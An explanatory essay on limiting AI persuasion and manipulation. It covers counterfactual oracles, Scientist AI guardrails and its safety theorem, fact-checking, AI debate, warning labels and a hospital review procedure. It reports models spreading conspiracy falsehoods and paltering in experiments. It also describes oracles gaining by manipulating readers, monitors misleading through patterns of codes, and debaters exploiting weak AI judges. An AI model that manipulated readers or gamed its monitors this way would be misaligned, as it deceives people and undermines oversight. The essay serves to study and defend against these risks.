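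Checking the logic around a moral question doesn't teach a system to answer it well. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a solver to confirm that in each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. No program could confirm which duty should take priority, so the researchers trained a small language model to write better arguments and had the model itself judge their quality.

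Training made the model more consistent and made it sound more decisive, but did not improve its judgment. On ambiguous moral questions, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted framing slightly more often. A larger model might do better.

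An automated philosopher could still publish a numbered list of premises, a conclusion and the checker's verdict instead of an essay. A hundred-word list would carry roughly 330 to 715 bits, a tenth as many as the full essay, and readers could see the reasons for the conclusion. But they would lose the examples and explanations that help people decide whether to believe a premise, and these make up much of the value of philosophy.

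### Logs without free prose

A log usually doesn't need to include arguments, so it is easier to restrict. Sutherland's report on the Riemann proof has a row for each check, with a short result such as "pass", and anyone with the same files can repeat the checks. However, its last column contains free text, which a stricter format would omit.

The hospital's ventilator monitor could write one line an hour for each machine, with the machine's number and one of eight status codes. For 64 machines, the codes would carry 4,608 bits a day, as many as an essay. But they can't convey an argument unless somebody decodes them, so the bit count overstates how much they can influence an ordinary reader. The monitor could still mislead through the pattern of codes, for instance by reporting faults only in one manufacturer's machines until the hospital replaced them.

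Fixed fields leave out whatever the designers didn't foresee. If no code means "kinked hose", the engineers won't learn about the hose. A code for "problem not on this list" would send someone to look at the machine, but they would have to find the fault without the system's explanation.

Because every machine must have a line every hour, a missing line is easy to notice. A false "working normally" looks the same as a true one, so engineers still need spot checks.

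Restricting the system to numbers removes alarming or soothing adjectives, but it also removes the context needed to interpret a reading. An oxygen level of 88% may be acceptable for a patient with chronic lung disease and dangerous for someone else. Numbers can also carry more information than necessary. Each extra decimal digit adds about 3.3 bits, so the log should round readings to the precision of the instrument.

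Engineers who don't want to read 1,536 lines a day will want a summary. An ordinary program could list the number of faults per machine, the three longest faults and any missing lines, and anyone could recompute the list from the log. But this list might show 40 faults without showing that they all followed the same software update. A language model might detect the connection, but it would also select what to leave out. The hospital could require the model to cite a log line for every statement, which would let engineers check what the summary includes, but they would still have to read the log to find out what it omits.

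## Removing the system's stake in how readers react

A short list of permitted answers limits how much a system can influence its readers, but training may still reward that influence. Two proposals try to remove this reward. A counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Scientist AI is a design for a predictor whose training ignores the effects of its answers.

### Rewarding only the hidden answers

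Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a design that is safe but useless. If operators always switch an oracle off before anyone reads its answer, and never reward it, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. But it also gains nothing by being right. To give it a reason to be right, they hide a few answers and reward only those:

1. Users ask about a quantity F that a program can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
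2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random draw usually lets people see the answer. In that case the operators first switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read what it wrote.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone for good. A program waits for the true value of F, scores the answer against it and gives the oracle that score.

The reward is therefore

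R = I_E · S(F, o),

where E is the event that the draw hides the answer, and I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which favours honest answers as long as they don't affect the outcome. One such rule is −(F − o)².

Since answers that people read earn nothing, the expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by the average score in the hidden cases. If m is the average value of F in those cases, the average score under this rule is

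−(variance of F) − (m − o)².

Nobody reads o in the hidden cases, so the oracle's answer can't change m or the variance. It can only affect the last term, which is zero when the oracle answers m. The best answer is therefore m, the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Hiding answers more or less often changes the expected reward but not the best answer.

The oracle earns zero whenever people read its answer, even if the answer tricks them into releasing the oracle. This holds only if the oracle can't fool the scoring program or influence the draw that decides whether people read the answer. Under the squared-error rule, a hidden answer earns zero at best, so an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by making sure people read all its answers.

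*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses networks of arrows to show how a counterfactual oracle differs from an ordinary forecasting system. In the ordinary system, a path may run from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The counterfactual oracle has no such path, because its reward comes from a world in which nobody read the answer.

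In the bank run example, suppose the chance of a run is 30% if the newspaper publishes no forecast. A counterfactual oracle scores best by answering 30%, and under the function used earlier, publishing that number lowers the true chance to 24.6%. The ordinary forecaster scored best by forecasting a 100% chance, which raised the true chance to 94.6%. Both forecasts are off by 5.4 percentage points, but the bank will probably survive the first and fail after the second.

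### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It had to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast.

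A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. The self-consistent forecast for that company is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The same formula gives the figures for other companies:

| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Counterfactual oracle's best forecast | Profit after publication | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
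| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.6 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

The researchers plotted the network's error during training separately for the hidden and public cases. The average squared error fell to zero in the hidden cases but not in the public ones, because there the network was forecasting what each company would have earned without a public forecast. The formula implies that a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of about 19 in the public cases, or a typical miss of 4.4.

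The network had only 26 numbers to learn and no means of planning a manipulation. The experiment therefore illustrates how much accuracy the design loses, but doesn't test whether the design would restrain a capable system.

### What the design gives up

Whether that inaccuracy matters depends on why people ask. As Holtman points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because someone acted on them. An engineer who learns that nine ventilators would fail next month if no one were warned can repair them. But the system would give the wrong number to an administrator who wants to know how many patients will come after the hospital publishes its waiting times.

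Even the hidden cases may not show how the hospital would run without forecasts. If the staff are used to getting a forecast every morning, they may call in extra nurses on a day without one. The oracle would then be predicting how the hospital copes with a missing forecast.

The oracle also learns slowly, because only hidden answers produce feedback. If the hospital asks one question a day and hides 1 answer in 100, it will score fewer than four answers a year. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design lets users ask many questions at once and adds up the scores, so one hidden session could produce a thousand scored forecasts. Hiding answers more often would also help, but a hidden answer could be a warning that somebody needed.

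The design allows answers of any length, provided a program can score them. For example, the oracle could name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. Under one suitable rule, an honest answer gets an average score of p², where p is the probability of the outcome it names. Naming an outcome with a 50% chance then scores 0.25 on average, while naming one with a 30% chance scores only 0.09.

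Someone has to make the scoring possible. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they must try it even in the hidden cases, or there will be no result to score the answer against. Everitt and colleagues discuss the question of how to ensure a healthy climate in 100 years. In principle, people could follow the advice and see what happened, but the reward would come too late to train the system, and bad advice would be very harmful.

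This excludes most philosophical questions, which have no measurable outcome. If ethicists read and graded the hidden essays instead, the system would again gain by impressing its readers.

The hospital could instead ask what share of 50 ethicists would support an age limit after a month's discussion. It would have to hold the discussion whenever the draw hid the oracle's answer, and a program could then count the votes. But this would tell the hospital only what ethicists are likely to think. Any explanation the oracle added would not affect its score, so it would have no more reason to make the explanation helpful than misleading.

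### When people ask again

The design also fails if users respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle is then rewarded according to what happens after people read the second oracle's answer. For the company that would have earned 6, the second oracle would forecast 6, publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8, and the first oracle would maximize its reward by forecasting 7.8.

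With a third oracle behind the second, the first would do best by forecasting 8.88, and with a long chain, by forecasting close to 10.5. These figures ignore the small chance that the draws hide several answers in a row. Chaining oracles this way brings back the effect of public forecasts, which the design was meant to exclude.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to ask again. This rule would be hard to keep when the question is urgent, and members of the public could still consult another company's oracle.

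Holtman proposes a variant in which the operators never hide a real answer. The system first learns a model of the real world. It then makes an altered copy of the model for planning. In this copy, people always see a blank screen. The system picks the answer that best predicts events in the altered copy, and shows that answer to real people.

This avoids losing useful answers, but the system must predict how people would react to a blank screen when it has never seen them get one. Holtman suggests using records of people receiving answers to unrelated questions, since such answers told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. The system's answers are only as good as the altered copy, and there are no hidden cases to check the copy against. A second oracle also causes trouble here if people in the altered copy would consult it.

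### Training a predictor without aims

Both of these designs change what a system gains from its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes training a system, called Scientist AI, that has no aims of its own. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data, favouring those that are simple and fit well. The other part uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

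According to the proposal, even this system could influence its readers, or have to choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts. Suggested precautions include keeping no memory between questions and asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

The second precaution puts the counterfactual oracle's condition into the question. This precaution can fail if the training data imply that the condition is impossible. Probability theory doesn't define the probability of an event given something impossible, so any answer would fit the training equally well, and something other than the evidence would determine which answer the system gives.

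### Recording who said what

A language model learns to continue human writing, which includes flattery, threats and sales talk. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a more formal version of Scientist AI, in which the predictor learns from such writing without imitating it. Before training, developers convert every text into a statement that is either true or false. They enter direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time.

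*AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data record only that the company said so. The predictor has to judge from all the available evidence whether the product is safe.

The predictor learns to estimate whether the claim in each such record is true, treating its truth as one possible reason somebody made it. A single fact can explain many records. If a drug works, for example, that helps explain the trial reports, the doctors' letters and the patients' comments. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favour such explanations because they are more compact than a separate explanation for each record.

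This may work less well in fields where the data contain few direct measurements. The predictor might then treat "X is true" as little more than "people like this usually say X". Bengio and colleagues think that estimating the truth of every claim will prevent this, but they describe it as an assumption to test. Researchers could test it by asking the predictor about the same claim in both forms and checking whether the answers differ when they should.

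If an article claimed that a year of life is worth less at 85, the data would record the claim as something the author wrote. The predictor could estimate how many ethicists agree, or how many patients an age limit would affect. But the design doesn't guarantee that the predictor would find the moral truth, and Bengio and colleagues limit their argument about accuracy to claims that are definitely true or false. Scientist AI could therefore supply facts for an ethical debate, but it couldn't replace an automated philosopher.

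### Training that ignores the consequences

In consequence-invariant training, developers fix the data in advance and penalise the predictor only when its probabilities differ from those the data support. What people do after reading its answers never affects its score. Developers also must not release whichever version made the fewest errors in live use, because that version may have done well by influencing events.

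The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. If someone asks what would happen after a newspaper announced a 90% chance of a bank run, it should answer that a run would be likely, but it gets no reward for causing the run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of possible futures that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged.

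In their example, a number rises or falls by 1 at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance of a rise anywhere from 25% to 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate once published, so checking accuracy would never reveal that a predictor was steering the number. But the two directions are mirror images, so a predictor that satisfies the definition and pushes the number up at −5 must push it down equally hard at 5. It therefore can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point. It could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the definition rules out only some kinds of steering.

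Developers may train a new predictor on data that includes what happened after they released the old one. The new predictor would then learn from a world that the old one had influenced, as happens in ordinary retraining. Scientist AI should handle this better, because it treats each published forecast as an event that has effects. But developers must also not choose future predictors by the effects of earlier ones. This would be difficult for a company whose customers were leaving because they disliked the answers.

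### Deciding what to release

A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides which answers people see. When several forecasts would each be accurate once published, it chooses between them by explicit criteria that an auditor can inspect. In the bank example, it would select 10% if the rule were to choose the least harmful forecast. The choice still largely decides the bank's fate, but the people who wrote the rule are openly responsible for that choice.

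The scaffold also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if people see the answer and if they don't. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), are higher by at least a set threshold if people see it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The guardrail withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, which increases the log-odds by 0.70, but releases one that raises the chance from 50% to 51%, which increases them by only 0.04, even though both add one percentage point. If the effects of 100 answers of the second kind added up, they would turn a 50% chance of harm into 98%. The design therefore also needs a limit on the total risk from all the answers, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to connect that limit to the threshold for each answer.

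Such a guardrail could check text from other AI systems, including the hospital's nightly essay. It would estimate whether releasing the essay would make the hospital more likely to turn away patients who would benefit from treatment. It could do this without finding the mistake in the argument. Making the essay more convincing wouldn't help it pass, because that would raise its predicted risk.

But someone must first specify the harm. If the specification covered only deaths caused by faulty equipment, the essay would pass. The 2025 proposal deals with vague rules by considering several plausible readings and blocking an output that is too likely to break at least one. People who disagree about rationing care would still disagree about whether an age limit is harmful.

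The guardrail is also based on the assumption that silence is safer, which is reasonable for an essay but dangerous for a warning that a ventilator is about to fail.

### The safety theorem

The 2026 paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The limit is

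chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If R is 1% and C is 100, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

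The short proof assumes that C is finite and that training can't reach any kind of predictor that random initialisation could never produce. Bengio and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that C and R are small, and this is the part open to dispute. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal that favours dangerous predictors, so any increase would be accidental.

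They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000.

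Bengio and colleagues use this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single false belief could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors had learned that agreeing with a distressed person is always harmless, R could be close to 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous errors might coincide with common ones, which would weaken the argument.

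The hospital essay is a harder case because the guardrail would only have to misjudge one essay. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction. Their argument therefore gives more assurance against a long campaign to gain control of the hospital than against one convincing essay that the guardrail fails to block.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

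A simpler result doesn't require C to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach the ideal predictor's, so its guarded answers become safe if the ideal predictor's would be. The result relies on the separate argument for accuracy, and it doesn't cover the imperfect predictor that a developer would release.

Both results measure danger by what the ideal predictor would infer from the data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even the ideal predictor may miss it.

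### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. An administrator could ask which of 50 essays is most likely to persuade the ethics committee, and an honest predictor would answer correctly. A guardrail might block the question, but only if its designers had thought to count this as harm.

The same ability makes the predictor useful inside an agent. Lu and Bengio describe a program that proposes a software patch and uses the predictor to estimate whether the patch would fix the fault or interrupt an essential service. Another program could use it to estimate the effects of a thousand possible messages, then send the most persuasive one. The predictor would have no stake in the result, but readers would face the same pressure as from a system trained to persuade them. The theorem does not cover deliberately slanted training data, interactions between several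 predictors, or the safety of using a predictor inside an agent.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss whether a predictor's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. Their design makes the predictor express intermediate reasoning as plain statements, then penalises it when the probabilities of those statements are inconsistent. This should expose some hidden reasoning. They accept that the method can't reveal anything the predictor has learned but can't put into words, and they call the problem only partly solved.

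### How far the work has got

No complete Scientist AI appears to exist as of late 2026. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting texts into records of who said what, but it doesn't provide a finished method or report experiments showing that current training methods can meet its requirements. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026), the organisation developing Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to help train and evaluate the system's core components.

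The full design calls for training from scratch to avoid the habits that language models pick up by imitating people. In the meantime, the 2025 proposal suggests adapting existing language models as guardrails, but warns that they aren't perfectly reliable.

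## Checks on the text, procedures for readers, and rules for developers

No finished Scientist AI exists to screen the hospital's essays, so the staff must use checks they can run now. The most obvious check is whether an essay's claims are true.

### What checking the facts can catch

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods as easily as it can talk them out of them. Each of their 3,996 American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model and rated it again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o:

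| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was free to lie, and it moved people towards a theory about as far as it moved others away from one. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for the truth gave the model no clear advantage on average. In the first experiment, people who read the case for a theory rated the arguments slightly higher (4.11 out of 5) than people who read the case against one (3.84).

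The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, while the model remained about as good at arguing against the theories. The rise was smaller partly because in about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be a 4.6-point rise, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the remaining conversations. The overall rise was therefore about 7 points smaller than the standard model's 11.9, with about 4 points due to weaker arguments and 3 to the model's refusal to argue for the theory.

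An automated philosopher would probably gain less from the same instruction. Facts about the moon landing count against the theory that NASA faked it, but no fact about survival rates will change a model's position on how much a year of life is worth at 85.

After the conversations, another copy of the model rebutted the false claims that participants had heard. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. The effect was strong, but the rebuttal came within minutes, and the researchers knew who had heard which falsehoods. The hospital's readers would first have to suspect that the essay needed correcting.

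The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which the researchers again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always argued for a theory when instructed to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build in a preference for the truth, but most had not. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 several leading models almost always tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories, though they tried less often when the topic was plainly harmful. GPT and Claude models have since improved, while Gemini models have become worse.

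### Why an accurate essay can still mislead

Most of the claims GPT-4o made in favour of the theories were accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can do it by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing two true statements together so that readers infer something false.

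The essay about patients over 80 would do well in a fact-check of this kind. Its mistake is to treat a true average as a rule for everyone. A checker who examines one sentence at a time has no reason to look for that mistake, but one who also examined the reasoning would find it.

Neither could refute the moral premise about the value of a year of life. The check might even make the essay more convincing. If a report marks 28 claims as correct and two as matters of opinion, a busy administrator may feel reassured, even though the conclusion depends on those two. A more useful report would list the uncheckable claims first, along with what would follow if each were wrong.

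### A second AI that argues the other side

Another way to expose a weak step is to give an equally capable system a reason to look for it. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which is right. The judge may know much less than the debaters. Each debater is meant to point out the other's mistakes, so that the judge only has to follow the criticism instead of finding the mistakes alone.

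*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debates between AI models help people correct their judgments. The study had 507 participants and used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a pair of statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

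For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one statement, which was the false one in half of the sessions. The researchers also grouped the judges of the debates and counted their votes:

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

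All three improvements after a debate were statistically significant. But with about a hundred people per condition, a single judge's 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% that guessing would give. The experiment gives better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges. Across the debates, people who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone.

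The nightly essay is like the single adviser, except that nobody can question it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged factual claims about COVID-19. Among participants who accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser disagreed with them. Debate did better overall than a single adviser and led to fewer harmful changes of mind.

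Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI is riskier. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly. Carro and colleagues also mention a 2026 study in which training debaters to win improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI that judged them. The same problem arises when developers train models on readers' approval.

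### Debate when nobody has the answer

The researchers could tell that debate helped because all these questions had known answers. If two systems debated an age limit, researchers could record which side won and how much the judges' views changed, but not whether those views had moved closer to the truth.

Researchers can still look for signs that something other than the arguments decides the result. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs, which used subjective questions and found that judges can favour the second speaker if that speaker sees the first one's argument before replying in the same round. This is a fault whatever the right answer is, because the order of speaking can't make a moral view more or less correct. In the newer experiment, both sides therefore wrote their arguments at the same time.

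Researchers could also test debate by planting a known flaw in a moral argument, such as a word that changes meaning halfway through, and counting how often the opponent exposes it and the judges understand the objection. This would measure how well debate reveals bad reasoning, even if nobody agrees on the right conclusion.

A good opponent could help the hospital's committee in the same way. It might bring up the 83-year-old with the broken hip, or the disabled patients whom the essay's premise would put at the back of the queue. The committee would then know what the premise implies, but would still have to decide whether to accept it.

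The opponent may also miss the same points as the essay's author, especially if the hospital uses the same model for both, and the debate would then leave those points out.

### Warning readers about the author

The hospital could also try to make its readers warier. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested different warnings on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. They discussed this belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

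Before the conversation, some participants read that AI systems may be biased and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than definitive sources. This had no detectable effect. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, which reduced persuasion by 23%. A stronger version added true information about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. This version reduced persuasion by 28%, with agreement with the mistaken belief falling by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points among people who saw no warning.

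These warnings clearly make true arguments less persuasive, since ChatGPT was defending an expert consensus and the researchers had forbidden it to make up evidence. The share of people who gave up the mistaken belief altogether fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The experiment had no group in which the model argued for something false, so it can't show whether a warning helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

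If a warning weakens sound and unsound arguments equally, it makes readers harder to persuade but no better at telling the two apart. Take the earlier example of 10,000 arguments for startling conclusions, of which readers accept 80 sound ones and 3,960 unsound ones. If a warning cut both figures by 28%, readers would accept about 58 sound arguments and 2,850 unsound ones, so still only 2% of the arguments they accepted would be sound. They would make roughly 1,100 fewer mistakes and miss 22 more truths, which may be worthwhile when a mistake could kill someone.

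In the transcripts, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote and argued more, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little evidence that they simply dismissed the model. Their resistance mostly protected a mistaken belief in this case, but the same effort could help someone reading a bad argument if it were directed at the argument's flaw. A label on the hospital's essays could read "This essay draws a rule for every patient from an average," which would give readers something specific to examine. A label reading "AI can make mistakes" would resemble the general warning that had no effect. If the hospital's finance department had chosen the essays' topics, readers should know that too.

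### A procedure for the hospital essay

The committee could adopt a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad argument at first sight:

1. Five people read the essay separately. Before they talk, each writes down a verdict, a level of confidence and the weakest step they can find.
2. Somebody else writes the strongest case against the conclusion, perhaps with the help of a different AI. The five readers then answer again.
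3. The hospital waits a month before it decides, and the system publishes nothing more on the subject in the meantime.
4. Under a rule that the hospital adopted before the essay appeared, no argument can authorise an irreversible act by itself.

Separate reading has some experimental support. Carro and colleagues got their best results by counting independent votes. When groups of people discussed a debate they had just watched, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. In groups of three copies of the same model, a judge that was alone in having the right answer abandoned it in 25.8% of cases, while one that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it in only 17.7%. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy further.

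One specific, written objection from any of the five readers should be enough to stop the process until somebody answers it. A majority vote would miss more mistakes, because someone may have picked the essay precisely because most people can't fault it. If each reader independently has a 30% chance of finding the mistake, there is an 83% chance that at least one finds it, but only a 16% chance that at least three do. The readers' chances aren't fully independent, so the real advantage is likely to be smaller than in this calculation. The rule will also hold up some good arguments, since readers will sometimes object to steps that are correct.

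The experiments on debate and on correcting conspiracy beliefs support the written counter-argument only indirectly, because they involved factual questions and the rebuttals of conspiracy theories came from a system that had been given the claims it had to rebut. The hospital should choose someone who knows the patients, because a doctor who treats people in their eighties is more likely to think of a case where the rule fails.

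Persuasion faded over time in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which is evidence for a delay. A month's wait gives the first impression time to weaken while the written objections remain available. But true beliefs may fade as well, so a delay favours whatever the hospital is already doing. The impression may never fade if new essays on the same subject arrive every night, so the system must not write about that subject during the wait. Urgent factual warnings should be exempt. If the system warns about a ventilator, for example, an engineer can inspect it immediately.

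The case for the prior commitment rests on reasoning, since none of these experiments measured how such a rule affects decisions. Someone who has just read a brilliant essay is badly placed to judge how much to trust brilliant essays, so the hospital should decide that beforehand. The rule must also state what else the hospital requires before withholding any treatment, such as outcome data for the patients concerned, approval from people who represent them and a legal review.

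The rule has two loopholes that need closing. An age limit could arrive in small steps that each look reversible, such as a slightly longer wait for patients over 80 this month and a longer one still the next, so the committee would have to judge the steps together. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, if patients die because the hospital never bought a machine. The rule can't prevent such deaths, but continuing as before shouldn't automatically count as safe.

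The hospital could also make everyone who supports a proposal sign a public statement of their reasons. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theories cut the proportion of people willing to share a supportive post by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for them had much less effect. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which changed private belief the most, raised that proportion by only 8.8 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. People may be more careful about a new belief when others will see it. However, the posts were only an exercise, unlike signing a hospital policy.

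### Refusing arguments that nobody can refute

Under this procedure, five readers can find no mistake and the committee can still say no. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this kind of refusal as reasonable in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. When young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's books, which rewrote ancient history around supposed catastrophes in the sky, and thought they were obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and then so did the replies to those rebuttals. This stopped when Alexander read other eccentric theorists, who seemed equally convincing but contradicted one another. Since most of them had to be wrong, Alexander concluded that feeling convinced about ancient history was no guide to the truth, and decided to accept what professional archaeologists believe.

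The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of an argument this convincing if the conclusion is true ÷ chance of one if it is false).

If an argument for a false conclusion is just as likely to be convincing as an argument for a true one, a convincing argument should not change a reader's estimate of the odds that its conclusion is true. The better an AI can argue for any conclusion, true or false, the less its convincing arguments should change that estimate.

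In the first conspiracy experiment, GPT-4o was on average about as persuasive for the theories as against them. Very large changes of mind were more informative, since 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. If we treat every theory as false, a change that large was roughly 2.3 times as likely when the argument was for the right conclusion as when it was for the wrong one. A doctor who gave the age limit a 1% chance of being right, and then changed their mind as much, should raise that to only about 2%. Following the argument would then make sense only if the benefit of being right were at least 49 times the harm of being wrong.

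Alexander recommends this attitude mainly for notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in unfamiliar fields. One of the essay's good examples is doctors, who ignore most exciting new studies until reviews have confirmed them. Many of those studies turn out to be wrong. Alexander contrasts doctors with clever people who have never been hurt by a bad argument and so might accept a good-sounding argument for terrorism.

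In a comment on the essay, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics wrote that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. Nobody knows whether he had found the mistake in the arguments or had refused to accept their conclusion. A few more dissents, even from justices who could not find the mistake, would have been enough to protect the people whom states went on to sterilize.

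The same attitude can also keep people from correcting old errors. Alexander admits that only the few people who never learn to distrust arguments can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. What sounds outrageous also depends on where a person grew up.

Refusing to act on an argument does less harm than refusing to listen to it. Suppose an essay argues that the hospital should stop tying confused patients to their beds at night. The committee needn't be sure that the argument is right, because it can try the change on one ward for a week, with extra nurses, and go back if more patients fall. Refusing to act does the most harm when the argument is right and the act is hard to undo. Doctors once believed that bleeding patients saved lives, and an argument for stopping would have looked to them like an argument for withholding treatment. Under the hospital's rule, they would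 have kept bleeding patients until somebody compared the patients they bled with those they didn't. The rule is therefore defensible only if the hospital also pays for that kind of comparison when one is needed to test an argument it can't refute.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

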